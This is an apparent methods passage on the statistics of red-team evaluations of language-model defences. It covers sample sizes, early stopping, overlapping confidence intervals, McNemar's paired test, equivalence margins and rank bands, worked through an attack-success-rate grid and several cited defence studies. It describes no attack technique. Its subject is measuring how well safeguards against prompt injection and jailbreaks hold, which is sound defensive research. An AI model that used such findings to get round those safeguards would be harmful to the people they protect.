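Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which still means missing one real difference in five. For two cells with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

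$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials in each cell. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last column of the table uses ten seconds per trial, as in the running example.

| True rates | Trials per cell | Time for both cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | about 90 | 30 minutes |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
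| 10% and 5% | about 430 | 2 hours 23 minutes |

All three defences in the table cut the attack success rate by a relative 40% to 50%, but demonstrating the last effect takes almost five times as many trials as demonstrating the first. With the 200 trials per cell planned in the example, a team has 80% power to detect a fall from 50% to 36%, or from 10% to about 3%. If the team promotes every cell with a success, only 89 trials per cell are left. That is still enough to tell 50% from 30%, but the chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% drops to just under half.

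The rates in this formula should not come from the screening pass, because the winner's curse exaggerates the gaps between promoted cells and their baselines. If a screen shows a rate of 50% without a defence and 20% with it, the formula gives 36 trials per cell. But if the true rate with the defence is 35%, 36 trials per cell give only a 26% chance of detecting the difference, and the team would need about 167. The smallest difference that would matter to a reader is a better starting point. *Hearsay or Fact?* set such differences in its plan.

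The formula also assumes two independent sets of trials. Repeating prompts within a set reduces the information per trial, while a paired comparison using the same prompts in both sets usually increases it.

If an attack searches for a working prompt, a claim about the attack method also needs repeated searches. Nguyen and colleagues point out that several responses within one search are not repeated trials of the whole procedure.

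Alotaibi and Ahmed ran three independent searches for each safeguard to test whether pairs of safeguards failed on the same harmful requests more often than chance would explain. For comparison, they measured how well repeated searches against the undefended model agreed with each other. After two searches, no pair exceeded that level of agreement. The third search lowered the level slightly, and five of the 21 pairs then lay above it. The excess was tiny compared with the uncertainty, so they didn't claim a difference for any pair.

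### Pooling the two stages

The screening trials have already been run, so leaving them out of the final count can seem wasteful. Geneticists faced the same choice when they searched very large numbers of genetic markers for links to a disease. To save money, they tested every marker on some of their subjects and only the most promising markers on the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis for two-stage genome-wide association studies* (Skol et al., 2006) compared analysing the second group alone with combining both groups. The combined analysis almost always had more power, even though it has to meet a stricter threshold to allow for every marker tested in the first stage.

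The advantage of pooling the two stages depends on the share of the data collected in the first stage. If a third or half of the subjects are in the first stage, discarding their data loses a lot of information. In the 288-cell example, a promoted cell has 20 screening trials and 200 confirmatory ones, so pooling them would narrow its interval by only about 5%.

Pooling without a stricter threshold also makes false claims more likely. Suppose a defence has no effect on a true rate of 50%, and the team promotes the cell because the screen showed a gap of at least 30 points in the defence's favour. If the team tests only the new trials, it has a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding that the defence helps. If it adds the screening trials and uses the usual threshold, the chance rises to almost 9%. The gain in precision is too small to justify that risk, so the team should leave the screening trials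 out.

Pooling makes more sense when trials are slow and the stages are similar in size, for instance when each trial of an attack takes three minutes and each stage has 50 trials. The team should then commit to pooling before the screen begins and simulate the whole procedure, including the promotion rule, for defences that have no effect. It can use the simulation to choose a threshold that keeps false claims as rare as intended.

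### Adding trials until a difference appears

After 200 trials, some comparisons will fall just short of a clear result. If the team keeps adding 50 trials to those comparisons and stops as soon as the two confidence intervals separate, it is more likely to report a difference that arose by chance. A 95% interval allows for error at one sample size chosen in advance, and each extra look adds another chance of error.

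If two cells have the same true rate, an ordinary 5% test after 200 trials finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the team tests after every 20 trials and stops at the first significant result, this rises to about 19%. Waiting until the cells' intervals don't overlap is stricter, but repeated looks still raise the false-claim rate, from about 0.6% with one look to about 3% with ten. With unlimited trials and looks, both methods would eventually find a difference between identical cells.

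In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Two standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement in 30% and 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so repeated checking caused the increase.

### Planned interim looks

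A team can test its results before the run ends if it plans these interim tests in advance and uses a stricter threshold than a single test would need. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies this approach, called group-sequential testing, to comparisons of language models. It divides the evaluation into batches and, after each batch, tests all the data collected so far. Pocock's method uses the same threshold for every test, set so that the overall false-positive rate is 5%.

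With two looks, the p-value at each look must be below about 0.029 instead of 0.05. To keep 80% power to distinguish a 20% rate from a 10% rate, the team plans looks after about 110 and 220 trials per cell, instead of a single test after 200. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the test ends at the first look almost half the time and uses about 170 trials per cell on average. If they are 30% and 10%, it ends at the first look about 95% of the time. If the defence does nothing, the test nearly always continues to 220 trials per cell. Two looks are easy to organise and would be a sensible choice for most small teams.

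### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets a team check the results after every trial. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as a series of ranges that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value throughout the test. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee for one sample size only. The confidence sequence's guarantee holds however the team decides to stop, but its range is usually wider at any given number of trials.

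Khosravi and Huo build theirs from imaginary bets, an approach that is easy to adapt to a defence. The team runs each prompt with and without the defence. A gambler starts with one unit of money and on each prompt stakes a fraction $\lambda$ of it on the attack succeeding only without the defence. The money changes from $W$ to

$$W(1+\lambda Z),$$

where $Z$ is 1 if that happens, −1 if the attack succeeds only with the defence, and 0 if both runs have the same outcome. If the defence doesn't help, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after each prompt and claim an effect once the gambler has 20 units.

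With $\lambda=0.5$, eight wins and no losses are enough, since $1.5^8$ is about 26. With one loss, ten wins are needed. If the true rates are 50% and 30% and the two outcomes for a prompt are independent, the test needs about 85 prompts on average. Instead of relying on one value of $\lambda$, Khosravi and Huo average over five values between 0.03 and 0.5. In their six-model simulation, their method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

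They also measured savings on existing results for 395 models. Deciding whether each model was among the top three on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were clearly far from the top. For the 20 best models alone, it took 31%. Savings in a grid should similarly be large in cells where a defence clearly works or fails, and small in close cases. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also notes that savings from early stopping depend on difficulty and that reliable stopping requires a valid sequential rule.

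These methods restrict how the team runs its trials. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee requires the team to fix the set of models in advance and, with a fixed benchmark, to put the items in random order. The team may stop testing a model at any time, but it may not choose the next item based on earlier results. This last restriction may lose little, since Hsu and Shekhar developed a version that allows active choice of questions and found that picking them uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more sophisticated rules.

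### Bayesian stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian alternative. Its program, optstop, updates its estimates as results arrive and stops testing an item or group of items when the interval around an estimate is narrower than a width the user sets. In nine test settings, each with about 200 items, ten repeats per item and a target width of 5 points, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The range for success-or-failure scores was 59% to 84%. Overall scores changed by 0.6 points on average.

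A well-designed confirmatory run would probably save less. Repeating the same prompt ten times often adds little information, which left a lot to cut. Pilditch expects smaller savings when an evaluation has fewer items or repeats. Very low success rates also make it easy to stop too early, because a cell without early successes quickly gets a narrow interval even if the attack sometimes works. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop.

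Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian results need a correction for early stopping. Pilditch holds that they are valid under any stopping rule. The argument is that $k$ successes in $n$ trials enter Bayes' rule as $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, whether the team fixed $n$ in advance or stopped because the results looked good. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) applies this to Bayes factors, which measure how far the data shift the odds between two hypotheses. The stopping rule multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the same amount and cancels, so even undisclosed early stopping is supposed to do no harm.

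The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder tested the idea by simulation in 2014. He drew true effects from the prior and collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. The reported odds were accurate, since among runs that ended with a given odds ratio, the two hypotheses were true in about that proportion.

De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, accept this result but object that it assumes the true effects are drawn from the prior. Most researchers use a default prior for convenience, and few believe it describes the world accurately. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true parameters instead of averaging over such a prior, early stopping could make the reported odds wrong. They conclude that only someone whose prior represents their actual beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule.

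*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) traces much of the disagreement to three meanings of "handling" early stopping. The first is that the calculation is the same whatever the stopping rule. The second is that the reported odds are right on average over the prior, as in Rouder's simulation. The third is that false claims stay rare when there is no effect. A Bayesian method can satisfy the first two without the third. For example, a 95% Bayesian interval based on uniform priors is close to an ordinary interval in large samples, so stopping when the Bayesian interval excludes zero would produce nearly as many false claims as the repeated 5% test.

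A team that promises readers a 5% false-claim rate needs the third property. To get it, the team can use planned looks or a confidence sequence, or simulate its Bayesian rule at several fixed true rates and adjust the threshold. Stopping when an interval is narrow is less risky than stopping when a difference appears, but the team still needs to check the interval's stated coverage. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples, not early stopping, but the intervals would mislead readers in either case.

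## What overlapping intervals say about a difference

After the confirmatory run, every promoted cell has a success rate with a 95% confidence interval. Most of the team's claims compare two cells, usually a defended cell and its undefended baseline. Many researchers check the two intervals by eye and claim a difference only if they do not overlap. This rule is much stricter than the 5% test readers tend to assume it matches, so a team that relies on it will miss some defences that work.

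Recent studies of attacks and defences still use this reasoning. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memories that agents store, reports that the intervals with and without lightweight defences often overlap substantially, and takes this as limited evidence that the defences help. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much privilege different defences leave open to an agent. Among the four defences it ran with two different models, every pair of intervals overlaps. Neither study concludes that the defences are equally good, and *MemForm* presents its intervals as descriptions of variability, not as formal tests.

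### How far apart the rates must be

Suppose two cells have observed rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, and each 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way. The intervals separate when

$$|\hat p_1-\hat p_2| > 1.96\,(s_1+s_2).$$

A 5% test compares the difference with the standard error of the difference itself. For independent samples the variances add, so the test finds a difference when

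$$|\hat p_1-\hat p_2| > 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}.$$

The first threshold is always higher because it allows for both rates being at the unlucky ends of their intervals at once, which happens much less often than one of them being there. If both standard errors equal $s$, the intervals separate at a gap of $3.92s$, while the test requires only $2.77s$. Two cells with the same true rate would show a gap of $3.92s$ or more about six times in a thousand (a p-value of about 0.006).

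*If we're so different, why do we keep overlapping?* (Wolfe and Hanley, 2002) describes when a difference between two estimates is statistically significant even though their confidence intervals overlap. With 1.96 rounded up to 2 and equal standard errors, this happens when the difference is between 2.83 and 4 standard errors. If one standard error is 25% larger than the other, the range is 3.2 to 4.5 times the smaller one.

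With the running example's 200 trials per cell, a gap can easily fall in this zone. Yasenov (2022), in *Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance*, works through rates of 56% and 44% with standard errors of 3.5 points, which is what 200 trials would give. The intervals for the two rates overlap, running from 49% to 63% and from 37% to 51%, but the interval for the difference runs from 2 to 22 points and excludes zero.

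The overlap rule errs mostly by missing significant differences. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) explains that a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap, although separated intervals do imply a significant difference. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which compares AI agents' success at attack and defence in hacking contests, states the rule only for separated intervals and also uses Fisher's exact test.

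The rule limits the rate of false claims even without normal approximations. Two intervals that contain the same true rate must overlap, so when the true rates are equal, the intervals can separate only if at least one misses that rate. With two 95% intervals, this happens at most 10% of the time. Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, notes that the actual error is often lower, and constructs intervals that can be compared by eye with proven error limits.

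Because the overlap rule is stricter than the test, it requires more trials. For 80% power with equal standard errors, the true difference has to be 2.77 + 0.84 = 3.61 standard errors of the difference under the overlap rule, against 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 under the test. The required number of trials grows with the square of these figures, so the overlap rule needs $(3.61/2.80)^2 = 1.66$ times as many. To show that a defence lowers an attack's success rate from 20% to 10%, a team needs about 200 trials per cell with the test and about 320 with the overlap rule, which adds 40 minutes of computing per comparison. A team that uses the overlap rule with only 200 trials per cell will detect the effect about half the time.

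### 83.4% intervals

A team that wants readers to compare cells by eye can draw shorter intervals. If each interval extends $1.386s$ either side of its estimate, two equal intervals separate exactly when the gap between the estimates reaches twice that, $2.77s$. These are 83.4% confidence intervals, because a normal distribution has 83.4% of its probability within 1.386 standard errors of its centre.

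The idea goes back to at least 1987, when an article by Moses, cited by Wolfe and Hanley, used bars of 1.5 standard errors for the same purpose. Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, credits the idea to the statistician John Tukey and lists several later researchers who unknowingly repeated his work under other names.

The right level depends on the ratio of the two standard errors, $k=s_1/s_2$. The general multiplier is

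$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{1+k},$$

which gives 1.386 when $k=1$ and approaches 1.96 as one standard error comes to dominate. A defence that works well makes the standard errors unequal. With the same number of trials, a baseline of 50% has a standard error 2.3 times that of a defended cell at 5%, and the matching level is about 86%. Intervals drawn at 83.4% would separate there at a p-value of about 0.07, so they would be slightly too lenient. A chart of many cells can't use a different level for every pair, which makes 83.4% a reasonable compromise for a chart but not a replacement for a test.

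Such intervals also need a clear label. An 83.4% interval misses the true rate about one time in six, so the 95% intervals still belong in the results table. Many charts show bars of one standard error, and two such bars stop overlapping when the p-value is about 0.16. A reader who applies the overlap rule to them will accept far too many differences as real.

### 42 and 27 successes in 100 trials

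Suppose an attack succeeds in 42 of 100 trials without a defence and in 27 of 100 with it, and the two cells use different prompts. The Wilson intervals are 33% to 52% without the defence and 19% to 36% with it. They overlap between 33% and 36%, so under the overlap rule the team can't claim that the defence helps.

The ordinary two-proportion test pools the cells to estimate a common rate, here 69 successes in 200 trials, or 34.5%. If both cells had that rate, the standard error of the difference would be

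$$\sqrt{0.345\times0.655\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)}=0.067.$$

The observed difference of 15 points is 2.23 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 83.4% Wilson intervals lead to the same conclusion, because they run from 35% to 49% and from 21% to 34% and do not overlap.

*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a shortcut for readers who have only a chart. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. When they overlap by half an arm (the distance from the estimate to a limit), it is about 0.05. Here the arms are about 9 points long and the overlap is under 4 points, which is less than half an arm, so the p-value should be below 0.05, and it is.

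A p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the team should also calculate an interval for the difference. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved confidence intervals for the difference between binomial proportions*, describes a method that builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If $x$ is the distance from the higher rate down to its lower limit, and $y$ the distance from the lower rate up to its upper limit, the lower limit for the difference $d$ is

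$$d-\sqrt{x^2+y^2}.$$

In the example, the lower limit is $15-\sqrt{9.2^2+9.4^2}$, or about 2 points. The upper limit, calculated the same way from the two outer arms, is about 27 points. The defence probably helps, but its benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015) found this interval comparable in coverage and precision to two more complicated ones.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for comparisons with little data. They draw many pairs of rates from the two cells' Beta posteriors, subtract one rate from the other in each pair, and take the middle 95% of the differences. With uniform priors, the interval here is about 2 to 28 points, practically the same as Newcombe's.

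Fisher's exact test avoids the normal approximation, so it is useful when successes are rare. It fixes the total at 69 successes and calculates the probability that dividing them randomly between the two cells would give a split at least as uneven as 42 to 27. This probability is the p-value, 0.037. The test is conservative, and Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with highly conservative priors. A common adjustment, the mid-p-value, counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.027.

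The overlap rule can also miss differences in very small cells. With 5 successes in 20 trials against none in 20, the Wilson intervals run from 11% to 47% and from 0% to 16%. The intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.047.

### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

All these calculations assume that the two cells use different prompts. In a grid, the team will usually run the same prompts with and without a defence, and prompts that succeed easily in one cell tend to succeed in the other. If the two outcomes have correlation $\phi$, the variance of the difference is

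$$s_1^2+s_2^2-2\phi s_1s_2.$$

A positive correlation makes the difference more precise, because the random choice of prompts tends to move both cells' scores in the same direction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it takes no extra runs.

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two cells disagree. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which the attack succeeds only without the defence, and $c$ the number on which it succeeds only with it. If the defence makes no difference, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For $b>c$, the exact two-sided p-value is therefore

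$$2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}.$$

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, applied this test to five models in three settings. Their defence surrounds an agent with rules and checks, which a search procedure adapts to each model and setting. For each of the 15 combinations, they ran 70 attack tasks both with and without the defence. The reduction was significant by McNemar's test in 13 combinations, but the Wilson intervals were separate in only 11. The table shows the two on which the methods disagree. The McNemar p-values are from the study, and the other p-values and the intervals for the difference follow from its counts.

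| | GLM-5, finance | Sonnet 4.6, file system |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without and with the defence | 15 and 7 of 70 | 7 and 0 of 70 |
| Wilson intervals | 13.4–32.4% and 4.9–19.2% (overlap) | 4.9–19.2% and 0–5.2% (overlap) |
| Two-proportion test, pairing ignored | p = 0.06 | p = 0.007 |
| Fisher's exact test, pairing ignored | p = 0.10 | p = 0.013 |
| Success only without / only with the defence | 10 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
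| McNemar's exact test | p = 0.039 | p = 0.016 |
| Interval for the difference, pairing ignored | −1 to 24 points | 3 to 19 points |
| Interval for the difference, paired | 2 to 22 points | 3 to 19 points |

For GLM-5, pairing the results by task changes the conclusion. Attacks succeeded in both conditions on five tasks and in neither on 53. The remaining tasks split 10 to 2, which is unlikely to be chance. For Sonnet 4.6, every direct test detects the reduction, and only the overlap rule misses it. Pairing adds nothing there because no attack succeeded against the defence, so the results in the two conditions can't be correlated.

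The exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance, and if there are only six, all must be in the same direction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact test because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, its false-positive rate averaged 2.0% instead of the nominal 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. It needed about 104 pairs to detect a 15-point difference with 80% power, while the exact test needed 113. For GLM-5, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.022. It is the better default for a small team, provided the plan for the confirmatory run specifies it.

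Pairing reduces the standard error more when the outcomes agree more strongly. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used the same 100 questions to compare language models before and after extra training. The paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. Even at 91%, an unpaired comparison would need about a fifth more questions for the same precision.

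That study calculates its intervals from the standard error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which has the same weakness as the Wald interval of a single rate. If no prompt changes its outcome, the interval has zero width. Newcombe calculated its coverage for samples of 10 to 100 pairs and found an average of 85%. Newcombe's own paired method subtracts $2\phi xy$ under the square root in the formula for the difference. With a small downward correction to $\phi$, its coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), a study of how much text models memorise, uses Newcombe's independent interval for separate samples and the paired one when two models score the same items.

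Pairing is especially effective when one defence contains another. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) tested 369 attacks on a single filter and on a pipeline that adds further checks to it. The filter let 257 attacks through and the pipeline 171. The pipeline can't let through anything that its first filter blocks, so the two differ only on the 86 attacks that the pipeline alone blocked, and the p-value is below $10^{-25}$. Six additional blocked attacks would have been enough for significance, whether the test used 50 attacks or 500.

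McNemar's test needs one result per prompt in each cell. If the team runs each prompt several times, it can average the repeats, as for a single cell, and analyse the difference between each prompt's two averages.

### The case for the overlap rule

Schenker and Gentleman conclude that nobody should use the overlap rule for formal testing unless they know its deficiencies and lack the information for a better method. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, recommend overlap checks for situations without a standard test. Several standard tests exist for comparing success rates, so under this advice there is little reason to use the rule on an attack-defence grid.

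Some researchers use the overlap rule even though they know it is conservative. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics*, a study of German health insurance claims, compares costs in bar charts by whether the intervals overlap, acknowledges that this is more conservative than a t-test, and puts the t-tests in an appendix. The rule is easy to explain, and a reader can apply it to any pair of cells in a published table, including pairs the original team never compared. It also misses few real differences when effects are large, as the 11 out of 13 reductions in *EvoSafeHarness* show.

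Convenience is a weak argument, however, because the same table supports better methods. Readers can run the two-proportion test from the counts and compute Newcombe's interval from the rates and their Wilson limits. The pairing is the only thing they can't recover from separate success rates, and a team can supply it by publishing $b$ and $c$ for each planned comparison.

A better argument for the rule is that binomial intervals don't account for repeated prompts, drift or judge errors, so a comparison should have some extra margin. With equal standard errors, the rule keeps the rate of false differences at or below 5% as long as the true variance is no more than twice the binomial variance. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, that covers 100 prompts run twice each, where the design effect is 1.5, but not 20 prompts run ten times each, where it is 5.5. In the second design, two cells with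 different prompts and the same true rate will have intervals that don't overlap about 24% of the time.

The margin that the overlap rule leaves for drift shrinks as the team adds trials, because the intervals narrow. Suppose two cells both have a true rate of 50% and the team runs them on different days. Suppose also that drift has a standard deviation of 5 points, a rough estimate from Rahman and Kim's repeated runs. The overlap rule then produces a false difference about 11% of the time with 200 trials per cell, and more than half the time with 2,000.

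The slack may also be too small to cover judge errors. In the earlier example, the judge missed more successes when the defence was in place, so a useless defence appeared to lower the success rate from 47.5% to 32.5%. With 200 trials per cell, the Wilson intervals run from 41% to 54% and from 26% to 39%. They don't overlap, so even someone using the overlap rule would wrongly conclude that the defence had an effect.

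Where these errors are small, the overlap rule's extra strictness only hides real differences, and it hides more of them when the cells share prompts. If the outcomes in two cells with equal standard errors have a correlation of 0.5, the intervals separate only when the paired p-value falls to about 0.0001. Showing a fall from 20% to 10% would then take about 280 prompts under the overlap rule and about 110 with a paired test. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) compares two monitors that improved interception of the same attacks by 7.4 and 10.0 points. Their intervals, 3.3 to 11.8 and 4.1 to 16.1, mostly overlap, and the study rightly doesn't claim a difference. But it gives no interval for the paired difference of 2.6 points, and the separate intervals don't show how precise that figure is.

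A team that wants more caution should therefore measure the omitted errors and include them, or choose a stricter threshold for a direct test, such as 1%, and report that threshold. The overlap rule is still a quick way to spot large effects in other people's tables.

Checking whether intervals overlap is least suitable for showing that a defence does no harm. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the belief that overlap means no significant difference among common misreadings of intervals. Li, Ma and colleagues come close to this misreading in their results on ordinary tasks. With 30 such tasks per combination, the intervals with and without their defence overlap in all 15 combinations, and they describe the loss of usefulness as within sampling noise. Over all 450 runs, however, the share of tasks completed fell from 83.1% to 79.8%, a net loss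 of about 15 tasks. That loss would be significant under McNemar's test on the pooled results if no more than about 50 runs changed their outcome.

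## What "inconclusive" should mean in a report

When a comparison shows no significant difference, the two cells may have nearly the same true rate, or the team may have run too few trials to tell them apart. These cases need different conclusions, because reporting "no difference" for both will sometimes be wrong.

In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a medical trial "negative" just because it found no significant difference. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

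Similar claims are common in AI research. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None had a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal, and five were reported in too little detail to assess.

### Four verdicts

To avoid this mistake, a team can choose a margin before the confirmatory run, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. It then calculates an interval for the change in ASR, the defended rate minus the baseline rate, and gives one of four verdicts:

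- **Lower**: the whole 95% interval is below zero.
- **Higher**: the whole 95% interval is above zero.
- **Equivalent within the margin**: the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin on both sides of zero.
- **Inconclusive**: none of these is true.

The third verdict comes from an equivalence test, usually the "two one-sided tests" procedure (TOST). With a margin of 5 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a reduction of 5 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out an increase that large. Each test uses a 5% significance level, and both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between -5 and +5 points.

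A score can be significantly lower than the baseline and still be equivalent to it within a chosen margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds, software that wraps a model in extra steps, affect its scores on safety benchmarks. One scaffold lowered the average score by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.2. The reduction is statistically significant but well inside the preregistered margin of 2 points, and the paper reports both facts. A team with a result like this should write "lower, but by less than 2 points".

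### Three defences against one attack

In the 288-cell example, suppose the team tests attack 5 on model 2 with a margin of 5 points. It was looking for attacks that get through, so it promoted only the defended cells with at least one success in screening. All the confirmatory cells use the same 200 prompts, and the team measures changes using paired comparisons with Newcombe's interval.

| Defence | Stage | Successes | ASR (95% interval) | Success only without / only with | Change in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
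|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Confirmatory | 80/200 | 40% (33 to 47) | | | Baseline |
| 1 | Confirmatory | 78/200 | 39% (33 to 46) | 4 / 2 | −1 (−4 to +2) | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 2 | Screening | 0/20 | 0% (0 to 16) | | | Not retested |
| 3 | Confirmatory | 56/200 | 28% (22 to 35) | 44 / 20 | −12 (−20 to −4) | Lower |
| 4 | Confirmatory | 70/200 | 35% (29 to 42) | 30 / 20 | −5 (−12 to +2) | Inconclusive |
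| 5 | Screening | 0/20 | 0% (0 to 16) | | | Not retested |

Defence 3 lowers the success rate, but the team can't claim that the reduction is larger than the 5-point margin, because it could be slightly smaller.

Defences 1 and 4 both lack a significant effect, but for different reasons. Defence 1 changed the outcome of only six prompts, which is good evidence that it does very little against this attack. Defence 4 changed the outcome of 50, and its interval includes both a valuable 12-point reduction and a 2-point increase. Its 90% interval, about −11 to +1, also extends beyond the margin.

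Without the pairing, the interval for defence 1 would run from −10 to +9, and its verdict would be inconclusive too. Equivalence is hard to show with separate prompts. If $p_d$ is the share of prompts on which the two cells disagree and $m$ is the margin, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

prompts when there is no true difference. With a 5-point margin, that is about 100 prompts if the cells disagree on 3% of them, as with defence 1, and about 860 if they disagree on 25%, as with defence 4. With different prompts in each cell and a rate of 40%, it would take more than 1,600 trials per cell. Halving the margin quadruples all these numbers.

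Singh gives the same formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28. The usual value for detecting a difference is 0.84, but showing equivalence requires two tests to succeed at once, so the actual power is only about 60%. The required sample sizes in Singh's tables are therefore too low. The main point, that disagreement between the two cells determines the required sample size, still holds.

### Choosing the margin

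The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect whether a model is deployed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to compare eight top-scoring models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. Both report results for stricter and looser margins, so readers who disagree with the choice can apply their own.

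A margin that is sensible when the attack success rate is around 40% can be far too wide when the rate is near zero. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time against one defence and 4% against another, the second defence lets through four times as many attacks, but the 3-point difference still falls within a 5-point margin. A team that cares about rare successes needs a smaller margin for those cells, and usually many more trials.

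Choosing the margin after seeing the interval makes the test meaningless, since some margin will always be wide enough to contain it. A report can still state what the data rule out. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) leaves the margin open and reports the tightest one its data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates its margins from the data, but calls them exclusion bounds and does not claim equivalence. One of its replications could rule out only effects of 0.43 standard deviations or more, and the paper describes that result as inconclusive. In the example, a team without a preset margin could write that defence 4 probably doesn't change the success rate by more than 12 points, which is true but not very useful.

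Even a well-supported equivalence verdict applies only to what the team compared. Gringras found that a scaffold with a second, critical agent was equivalent to the plain model on average across four benchmarks, but on only one of them individually. Similarly, a defence that makes no difference on average across a grid may matter in particular cells.

Equal rates can also hide changes in which prompts succeed. Among 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, Singh found 145 with exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. If a defence blocks 30 prompts that used to succeed but lets through 30 that used to fail, the ASR stays the same, so the table should include both counts.

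### Rank bands

Verdicts on pairs don't always add up to a ranking. Suppose attacks A, B and C succeed in 96, 80 and 64 of 200 trials, with different prompts for each attack. The Wilson intervals of A and B overlap, and so do those of B and C, but A and C are clearly separate. The intervals for the differences give the same picture:

| Pair | Difference in points (95% interval) | Order |
|---|---|---|
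| A and B | 8 (−2 to 17) | Unresolved |
| B and C | 8 (−1 to 17) | Unresolved |
| A and C | 16 (6 to 25) | A is higher |

Ranking attacks A, B and C first, second and third would overstate the evidence. Calling A and B tied, and B and C tied, would suggest that A and C are tied too.

A rank band gives every rank an attack could still have. The best possible rank is one more than the number of attacks shown to be stronger, and the worst is the total number of attacks minus the number shown to be weaker. A is therefore first or second, C is second or third, and B could have any rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds its sets of possible ranks this way, from intervals for differences.

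*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses such bands to decide whether a model belongs in the top $K$, and the answer can be yes, no or unresolved. In the example, A is certainly among the two strongest attacks and C is certainly not the strongest, but it is unresolved whether A is the strongest. Both methods use intervals wide enough to hold for all the pairs at once.

Arawjo's evalstats package also prints rank bands, with a plain-language summary such as "tied with Gemma as best". The bands are useful, but "tied" is a poor word because readers may think the two models perform equally well, when there just isn't enough evidence to tell them apart.

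### Verdicts and decisions

A team can sometimes decide on a defence even when its comparison with the baseline is inconclusive. Suppose the team will accept a defence only if the upper limit of the interval for its ASR is below 10%. Defence 4 has an interval from 29% to 42%, so it fails whether or not it improves on the baseline. Defence 3 also fails, although it has a clear effect. The table therefore needs the interval for each rate as well as the interval for the change.

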